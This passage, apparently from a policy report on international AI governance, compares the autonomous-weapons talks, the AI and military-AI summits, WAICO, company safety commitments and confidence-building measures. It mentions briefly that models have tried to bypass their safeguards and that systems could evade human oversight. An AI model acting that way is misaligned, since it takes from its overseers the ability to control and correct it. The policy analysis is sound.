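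Other states can learn little about a government's plans from its acceptance of the human control requirement. Russia welcomed the report, but its delegate said that each state should decide what form human control takes and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. If each state decides this, a government that planned to let its drones attack with almost no supervision could still accept the requirement.

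### What the review conference decided

By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and 66 of them were parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Those 66 were just over half of the convention's 128 parties, so a simple majority vote could have started negotiations, but the consensus rule allowed the remaining parties to refuse. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents. The United States and Russia are rivals, but both apparently wanted to keep their freedom of action on this question, and trust between them would not remove that motive.

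The pressure from outside the convention was considerable. Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October. Votes in the Assembly can show how isolated the opponents are, but its resolutions do not bind them.

The review conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

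Both judgements are reasonable. The parties have moved from listing elements to developing an instrument, which opponents of a treaty could have prevented. However, they have again postponed deciding whether it will be binding, and Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, while conflict and civilian deaths were increasing.

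### Why states accept a rule that slows them down

A veto lets a state join talks with governments it does not trust. Suppose a state would gain 2 from a good text and lose 6 from a bad one that restrained its own forces while a rival cheated. It sees a 30 per cent chance that the other states would adopt the bad text by majority vote. Taking part is then worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4

If staying away is worth 0, the state stays away, and it would join only if it thought the chance of a bad text was below 25 per cent. With a veto it can stop the bad text, so taking part is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and it joins even though it trusts the other states no more than before. The veto partly substitutes for trust, much as monitoring did in the earlier example.

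A state that stays away can refuse to sign the treaty, so it may avoid part of the loss. But a rule that most countries have accepted can still embarrass the state or make its allies reluctant to sell it weapons. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, a position consistent with valuing its veto.

Every other state has a veto too, and some will use it against good texts. If the chance of a good text falls from 70 per cent to 10, taking part is still worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so states have a reason to keep coming even when they expect almost no result. This is consistent with more than a decade of talks in which the main military powers stayed without settling whether to have a treaty. So their attendance is not good evidence that they want an agreement.

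Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write their own, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. They finished that treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might be strict and clear, and it might persuade some armies to hold back, but it would do less for trust between the leading military powers, because each would still be free to build the weapons the others fear. If the supporters stay, they keep those powers in the negotiations, but any one of the 128 parties will still be able to block a binding protocol when the two years end.

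## Summits and groups with chosen members

A government that hosts its own summit can avoid the consensus rule that delays the talks on autonomous weapons and publish a text even if some states object. The host also decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and usually writes the first draft.

Suppose a host invites 100 governments and proposes that they warn each other whenever tests show that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Forty accept, but the other 60 would accept only a sentence calling such warnings "important". The host can publish a firm promise with 40 signatures or a vague sentence with 100. The firm promise is better evidence about its signers, because a government that did not mean to give warnings would have some reason to refuse. If every government signs the vague sentence, the signatures provide almost no evidence about any of them.

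### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, kept the guest list short and limited the subject to the extreme risks of frontier AI. He invited China despite objections within his own party. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

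Sunak again chose who attended on the second day, when a smaller group of governments met leading companies to discuss testing models before release. Chinese officials had agreed on a description of the danger, but China did not back the plan that came out of this meeting and had no part in the practical arrangements for dealing with the danger.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU supported a longer statement by ministers. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories, naming systems that evade human oversight and systems that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies also made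 safety commitments.

France shifted the focus of the summits when it hosted one in Paris in February 2025. President Macron co-chaired it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and used it to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France. The main statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It did not take up the thresholds from Seoul, although the International AI Safety Report had come out in time for the meeting. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

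The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The United States disliked the direction of the text. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain wanted more substance, and a government spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The list of signatories does not show these reasons, so other governments have to look at what each country said to learn anything from the refusals.

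India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, becoming the first developing country to host one. The summit's declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI and listed voluntary initiatives for sharing tools and knowledge. By the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. The United States rejected global governance of AI at the same summit but could still endorse the declaration because it imposed no rules.

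| Summit | Official name | Support for the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed |
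| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and international organisations | Signed | Signed |

The subject changed partly because of who was hosting. France wanted investment for its own companies, and India wanted access to computing power for countries that have little of it. But even if France had held a summit on extreme risks, it would have faced a new American administration that disliked the topic. The wider guest list also included more governments without a frontier developer. They can do little if a company in California loses control of a model, so they are more likely to ask what AI will do for their schools and farms.

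The growing number of signatures is a poor measure of progress on trust between Washington and Beijing. Both governments signed the Bletchley Park text, which described a danger, and the New Delhi text, which promised little. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which called for more specific work on dangerous capabilities. Switzerland, which has no leading AI developer to promote, will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It could return to the thresholds, though some countries that signed in New Delhi might then decline to sign.

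### Summits on military AI

A separate series of summits deals with the responsible military use of AI, which the UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to consider. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a "call to action" on responsible use. The organisers did not invite Russia, which was then a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

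At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which also had no legal force. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text set out 20 principles. It affirmed that humans are responsible for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

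| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Support fell as the texts became more specific, but politics also changed between the meetings. Reuters reported from A Coruña that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some delegations reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma: they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. If he was right, governments needed some trust in each other before they would endorse the A Coruña text, and the summit was supposed to create that trust.

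The 35 endorsements are some evidence of those governments' intentions, because 50 others could have endorsed but did not. However, they are mostly evidence about countries such as Germany, Canada and South Korea, whose neighbours and allies already had some idea of their intentions. Beijing and Washington have learned less about each other from each successive meeting in the series.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in The Hague in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. A government that sponsors a declaration can base it on practices its armed forces already follow, so it has to change little to comply. Its rivals may then refuse to endorse the declaration partly because of who wrote it, even when they don't object to the contents.

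### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. That October it published 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, then turned the code into a questionnaire, which opened in February 2025.

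Any organisation that develops advanced AI may answer the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover how the organisation identifies and manages risks, protects its systems and reports to the public. They also cover its internal governance, the labelling of AI-made content, safety research and benefits to society. Twenty organisations had reported when the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, but no Chinese developer.

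All signatories to a summit declaration endorse the same text, whereas companies that fill in a questionnaire each give their own answers to the same questions. When asked whether outsiders test its models, one company may name the testers and describe what they had access to, while another says that it "values external perspectives". Officials in other countries can compare the two answers and check a year later whether the second company's has become more precise. Gaps are also easier to notice than in a company's own report, because the company chooses which headings that report includes.

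The OECD does not verify the answers, so a company could exaggerate. A public lie carries some risk, because an employee might expose it and investors or consumer regulators might act on it, but a vague answer is usually safe. The reports also come from companies, which cannot speak for how their governments will use the technology. China could learn from the reports how American developers say they handle risk, but the United States would learn nothing comparable about Chinese developers unless those developers answered too.

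### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has hosted an annual AI conference in Shanghai since 2018, and it used the 2026 conference to found a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in the city. On 16 July, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the Global South.

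The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI (Magliveras, 2026). Its stated purposes are to make AI available to everyone, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. The organisation would match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, train people, support open-source software, and align members' rules and technical standards. Magliveras, a professor of international law, thinks it could also adopt binding principles without a further treaty, which would make it more than a dialogue forum.

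Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to the news agency Sputnik (2026). By 12 August there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese foreign minister. None belongs to the G7 or the EU. Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of the Russian expert council on BRICS (a group of large non-Western economies), wrote in the newspaper *Kommersant* that seven of the 11 BRICS members had signed, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not. India wants to speak for developing countries itself and can cite its own summit in support.

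The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November, according to Sputnik. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November in one place as the date the agreement enters into force and in another as the date for the Russian decree, so it has probably confused the two. Only China and Russia are known to have completed their procedures, so the organisation was one ratification short in late November, and most founders had signed but were not yet bound.

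Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus if it can. If it cannot, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. No state therefore has a veto, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the veto keeps the major powers taking part. If everyone present votes, a decision can pass with the support of about four ninths of all members.

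| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained and the council did not count abstentions as votes. His main concern is still justified, because if just three states ratified, China and one partner could take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

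Formally, 18 members could also outvote China. But China supplies the headquarters, keeps the official record of the agreement, and has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 states. A government that wants some of those places will hesitate to vote against China. Sytnik also criticises the agreement for creating no permanent scientific body independent of the members, setting no limit on how much one donor may give, and not requiring a public register of contributions. Its rules for choosing the chair take account of the world's regions but do not require them to take turns. Her criticisms are more persuasive because she writes from a founding member and favours cooperation with the organisation.

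Founding WAICO is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China would found such a body whether it wanted to share AI fairly or mainly wanted customers and influence over standards. China could signal its intentions more credibly by publishing a list of donors, accepting a cap on its own contributions, or letting outside scientists criticise Chinese models in the organisation's name.

The new body is also in tension with China's view that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, although the agreement commits it to working towards convergence with the UN's process. António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Sytnik gives a practical reason for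 having both. The UN can bring 193 states together to agree on principles, but it does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models.

### Washington's refusal and the rival coalition

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

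Trump rejected common rules but not all cooperation. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he called for the two countries to cooperate on superintelligence. The account describes no specific safety mechanism, although the two governments had agreed in September to set up an incident channel. Other states can be fairly confident that this administration will stay out of any body that could outvote it, but they know little about how far it would choose to restrain American developers.

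The United States does organise groups of its own. In 2025 it started Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition on the supply of chips, minerals and AI systems, which about two dozen countries have joined. The State Department has since drafted a letter to 35 countries that signed a related American statement in June 2026. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes the letter's advice to "choose deliberately". The draft says that countries cannot belong to both Pax Silica and duplicate initiatives that make conflicting demands. It does not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it.

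Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both groups. The United States welcomed it in June as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement a month later.

### Whether several forums are better than one

A small group can act sooner than the whole United Nations. Britain announced its summit in June 2023 and held it that November, whereas the General Assembly decided to hold a Global Dialogue and then took eleven months to agree on how it would work. Groups can also try different methods. The OECD, for example, could use 20 volunteers to test whether a questionnaire for companies would produce useful answers.

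*AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a policy paper from the Bennett School at Cambridge, draws on 714 documents by the UN, NATO, the OECD and the World Trade Organization. It recommends that governments cooperate in particular fields, where they can build on practical results, rather than seek agreement on broad principles first. Governments that disagree about human rights might still agree on how to report a faulty medical AI system.

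Several forums also give states a second route when one is blocked. Suppose three forums each have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing on a common form for reporting AI incidents. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66 per cent. But if the United States and China belong to all three and either would block the form everywhere, the second and third forums add nothing. The extra routes help most when the obstacle belongs to one forum, such as a crowded agenda, a clumsy draft or a host that one side dislikes. They help least when a major power objects to the substance.

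States can also avoid questions by choosing which forums to attend. A government that dislikes outside testing can praise safety in a forum that deals only with training and investment, and stay away from the one where scientists discuss test results. It can then build a long record of attendance without answering any difficult questions. In a single forum with a fixed agenda, other states would at least notice that it had not answered.

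The number of meetings burdens small governments. In February 2026, the military summit in A Coruña came just before the summit in New Delhi. In July, the signing ceremony in Shanghai came nine days after the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The experts on autonomous weapons also held their own sessions. A ministry with two people who follow AI cannot prepare properly for all of these. Its staff may read out general statements or rely on a larger partner's draft, and other delegations then learn little about the small country's own position.

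IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns that the two coalitions could do more serious harm by dividing countries into separate technological blocs, one centered on Washington and the other on Beijing. If each group adopted its own tests and its own definition of an incident, one side's honest report might look evasive to the other. Countries that belong to both can reduce this danger, because their engineers would know both sets of standards and their diplomats would hear both sides' complaints.

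The dispute over Kazakhstan therefore matters despite the country's small share of the AI industry. Sytnik points out that Kazakhstan has broken no formal rule, since the Shanghai agreement allows members to join other groups and the American warning letter is still a draft. If Washington sends the letter and Kazakhstan has to leave one coalition, other governments that were considering both will probably choose one from the start.

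## Companies and civil society in governments' forums

Kazakhstan's diplomats cannot predict what a frontier AI model will do, and often officials in Washington and Beijing cannot either. Companies build the models, and much of the criticism of them comes from researchers and campaigners outside government. When official forums admit these groups, the groups supply technical facts, make promises of their own, press governments to act, and check whether others keep their promises. Each of these activities can increase or reduce one state's trust in another.

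### Technical facts from interested parties

An engineer from a frontier company can tell a forum things that diplomats don't know, such as how often a model has tried to bypass its safeguards. If her account matches what her government has said, a rival state has some reason to believe that government on other points too, but a mismatch will reduce the rival's trust, perhaps rightly.

Governments also have to take into account what a company sells when they listen to its advice. On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting called by France. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Delangue argued that attacks may increasingly come from closed,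 proprietary systems and that defences are more likely to rely on open tools, as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) reported. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. These commercial interests do not make any of the speakers wrong, and Yoshua Bengio, who spoke as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, also called the dangers "real and imminent".

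Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House's Michael Kratsios wanted governments to develop their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. He argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology people do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian report. The Chinese ambassador's call for stronger rules and emergency response was closer to Amodei's requests. A Chinese official could learn from the meeting that the head of a leading American company says he would accept outside checks, and that the US government does not want a global body to impose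 them. None of the three executives ran a Chinese company, so American officials learned nothing similar about China.

Military work makes companies less convincing as neutral experts. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. American officials allege that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A rival state may therefore treat an engineer from any of these companies as a representative of her government.

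*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed experts about the groups involved in AI governance. The experts rated companies lowest, largely because of their profit motive and secrecy. They trusted researchers and civil society most but thought these groups had too little influence. The students recommend inviting the people who develop models instead of companies' policy staff. Developers can answer follow-up questions that policy staff would have to refer to colleagues, although both work for the same companies.

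### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). For example, a company might find that its new model can guide a biology student through making a pathogen. If it could not reliably prevent this, it would have to withhold the model and perhaps stop developing it.

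Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories. It signed at a summit where the Chinese government declined to sign the official declaration (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese firms beforehand. In February 2025, two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined, as did the American firms Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

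By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing organisation METR.

| Home of the company | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.ai, MiniMax, Zhipu |
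| Elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates), Naver (South Korea) | Mistral (France), Samsung (South Korea), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |

Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026. Z.ai's chief executive had, however, signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Signing required little of him, but a published framework would have let outsiders check whether his company was following it.

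A published framework is also weak evidence of what a company will do. Only eight of the 12 frameworks in METR's survey set conditions for halting development, so 12 of the 20 signatories had not included the strongest Seoul promise in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They are low partly because those industries have had decades of practice. A company that adopted the best feature of every existing framework would have scored 54 per cent. Many frameworks state only that the company "may consider" a major step such as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its word.

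An earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023, had similar results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave 16 companies an average score of 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some of those that scored zero may therefore have protections they did not disclose, but a foreign government cannot tell which ones.

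According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated further in 2026, weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous thresholds (also reported in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Such a conditional pledge is weak evidence of restraint. A company that wants to stop might make one because stopping alone could hand the lead to someone less careful, but a company that never intends to stop could also make one if it expects its competitors to continue.

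In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments similar to the Seoul ones, sometimes with identical language. They put more emphasis on data security and open-source models and less on thresholds. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance became a basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. American officials may therefore be able to learn something from the Chinese pledges about what the Chinese government will accept, while Chinese officials can learn much less about the American government from American companies' pledges.

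### A government cannot promise for its companies

State A may trust state B's government completely and still have reason to doubt its promise. In the earlier example, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will. Suppose B's government sincerely promises restraint, but B has five frontier developers and each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is

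0.9⁵ = 0.59

so A races. If a law with serious penalties raised each company's chance to 95 per cent, the result would be 0.95⁵ = 0.77, and A would hold back. Pledges that depend on competitors make the problem worse, because one company that breaks ranks releases the others.

Britain learned early that a government can rely little on such promises. At Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let the country test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had reportedly not yet given this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

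Legislation can make a company's promises legally binding. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This gives other countries a firmer assurance than a company's public statement, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

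In the Seoul text, companies agreed, where appropriate, to give trusted bodies such as their home governments details too sensitive to publish. American officials may therefore learn more about OpenAI, and Chinese officials more about Zhipu, but neither government necessarily learns more about the other's companies.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that later gathered more than 1,200 signatures. It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although *Employees at the world's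 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presented the statement as a call to slow development.

The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that they did not all want the same thing. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

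John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating "common knowledge", in which people share a belief and know that the others share it. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who wants to stay with the group may still chase a rabbit if he does not know that his companions want to stay. Engineers at several competing companies learned from the letter that many of their counterparts were worried too. But the senior signatories The Decoder names all work for American companies or their subsidiaries, so Americans learned little from the letter about what Chinese engineers would accept.

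OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, although the chief scientist of its AI laboratory had signed. Such pressure could make an American promise more credible abroad, since a government that broke it would face informed critics at home. It could also reduce trust if American officials thought that only their side was under pressure. Chinese employees would risk more by publicly asking Beijing to change its policy, so their silence would not show that they disagreed with the Americans.

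### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners have had more success with weapons than with AI companies. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 as a coalition of six organisations. It first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states now discuss autonomous weapons. In May 1996, a review conference there tightened restrictions but did not agree on a ban. That October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines. Austria supplied a draft. At the negotiations in Oslo, states could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and the campaign had a seat and could speak. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and did not sign when the other states refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

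Some of the people from the landmine campaign helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, including Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign. More than a decade later, states still have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The difference was partly due to the weapons themselves. In the 1990s mines were killing or maiming thousands of people a year, mostly civilians, and survivors could describe their injuries to delegates. Many soldiers also thought that armies could manage without mines. In 1996, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. By contrast, the leading military powers expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, and campaigners have to argue largely about future victims.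 A state can also count its mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, whereas a software update could remove a drone's need for an operator's approval to attack.

The landmine campaign also had the backing of Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa, which were willing to risk giving up their own mines and going ahead without the major powers. More than 70 states have said they are ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and Austria hosted a conference on them in Vienna in 2024. But these states have so far sought a treaty mainly in a forum where any party can block it, whereas Canada moved the landmine talks out of such a forum.

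These differences partly explain the choice of forum. A mine treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still protect people in Cambodia or Mozambique, because the governments there could join it and clear the mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without those three powers, so its supporters have more reason to stay in the consensus forum.

The landmine treaty did little to build trust between rivals. Campaigners had persuaded Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to give up landmines, but Russia had never joined, so the treaty gave the five governments no assurance about Russia. In 2025 they decided to leave it, citing the Russian threat.

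### Checking whether promises are kept

The landmine campaign continued its work after states signed the treaty. From 1999 its researchers published *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report on how states were dealing with mines, including states outside the treaty. A government could compare another state's official report with an account from people who had visited the minefields, so it had less need to rely on that state's word or on its own intelligence services.

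The Future of Life Institute does similar work on AI companies. In July 2026 its seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yi Zeng in Beijing, graded nine firms. None scored above a C+, and the three that failed came from the United States, China and France. These grades are hard to dismiss as favouring one country.

They are less reliable as a measure of what companies do in private. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese firms to answer the institute's questionnaire, so a low grade may partly reflect silence. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so a company that gets a bad grade can accuse it of bias. Companies' promises can also be vague, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without explaining why, so outsiders cannot tell a reasonable revision from a retreat. A monitor who assumes the worst could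 then damage trust between states even if no company has acted in bad faith.

### How many people should be in the room

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) write that civil society groups could do more before the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva than during it. Both are from the research group Digital Futures Lab, and their piece appeared on the blog of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights organisations. Civil society sent more written submissions than any other type of group, and more than half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Participants could comment on the Dialogue's design as well as its subjects. Concerns that campaigners had raised for years, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, also appeared in the Scientific Panel's report and in side sessions.

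But these groups could not hold anyone accountable for the harms they described. Aneja and Gupta write that delegates seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible, and that military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion. They want a formal procedure for using evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and recommendations. They also want the Dialogue to set out mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits, which would be hard to achieve because its members agreed to attend on the basis that it could not bind them.

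People who favour small security talks draw the opposite conclusion. Founders Pledge, for instance, argues that extra participants make agreement harder. Extra participants also make it riskier to speak candidly. If each person in a meeting has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a sensitive remark, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent with ten people and 87 per cent with a hundred. A Chinese officer who might privately admit a fault in an early-warning system would probably read out a prepared statement if campaigners and foreign companies were present.

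The Oslo negotiations are only a partial answer to this argument. Campaigners were in the room, and governments still finished the landmine treaty in under three weeks, but most of those governments already wanted a ban. Rival states discussing the weak points of their nuclear command systems have better reasons to keep outsiders away. If they reach an agreement, they could still publish their commitments so that outsiders can check whether they are kept.

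## Notification, emergency contacts and other confidence-building measures

Rival armed forces can agree to tell each other what they are about to do, even if they want to keep outsiders away from their talks. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that makes a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Suppose state A moves 15,000 soldiers towards its border with state B every autumn for an exercise. Without notice, B's officers see a force that could invade next week. If A sends the dates, place and number of troops six weeks earlier, B's officers can check the troops against the notice. They can treat an exercise that matches as routine and an unannounced deployment of that size as a warning.

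Advance notice of a military exercise makes a surprise attack harder, although it doesn't prove that the state sending it is peaceful. To attack under cover of an exercise, that state would have to send a false notice or omit one it normally sends, and the other state might spot either in time.

### Four agreements from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his urgent telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline with two teleprinter links, one by cable and one by radio. They chose text because translators could work from it carefully and nobody could mishear it.

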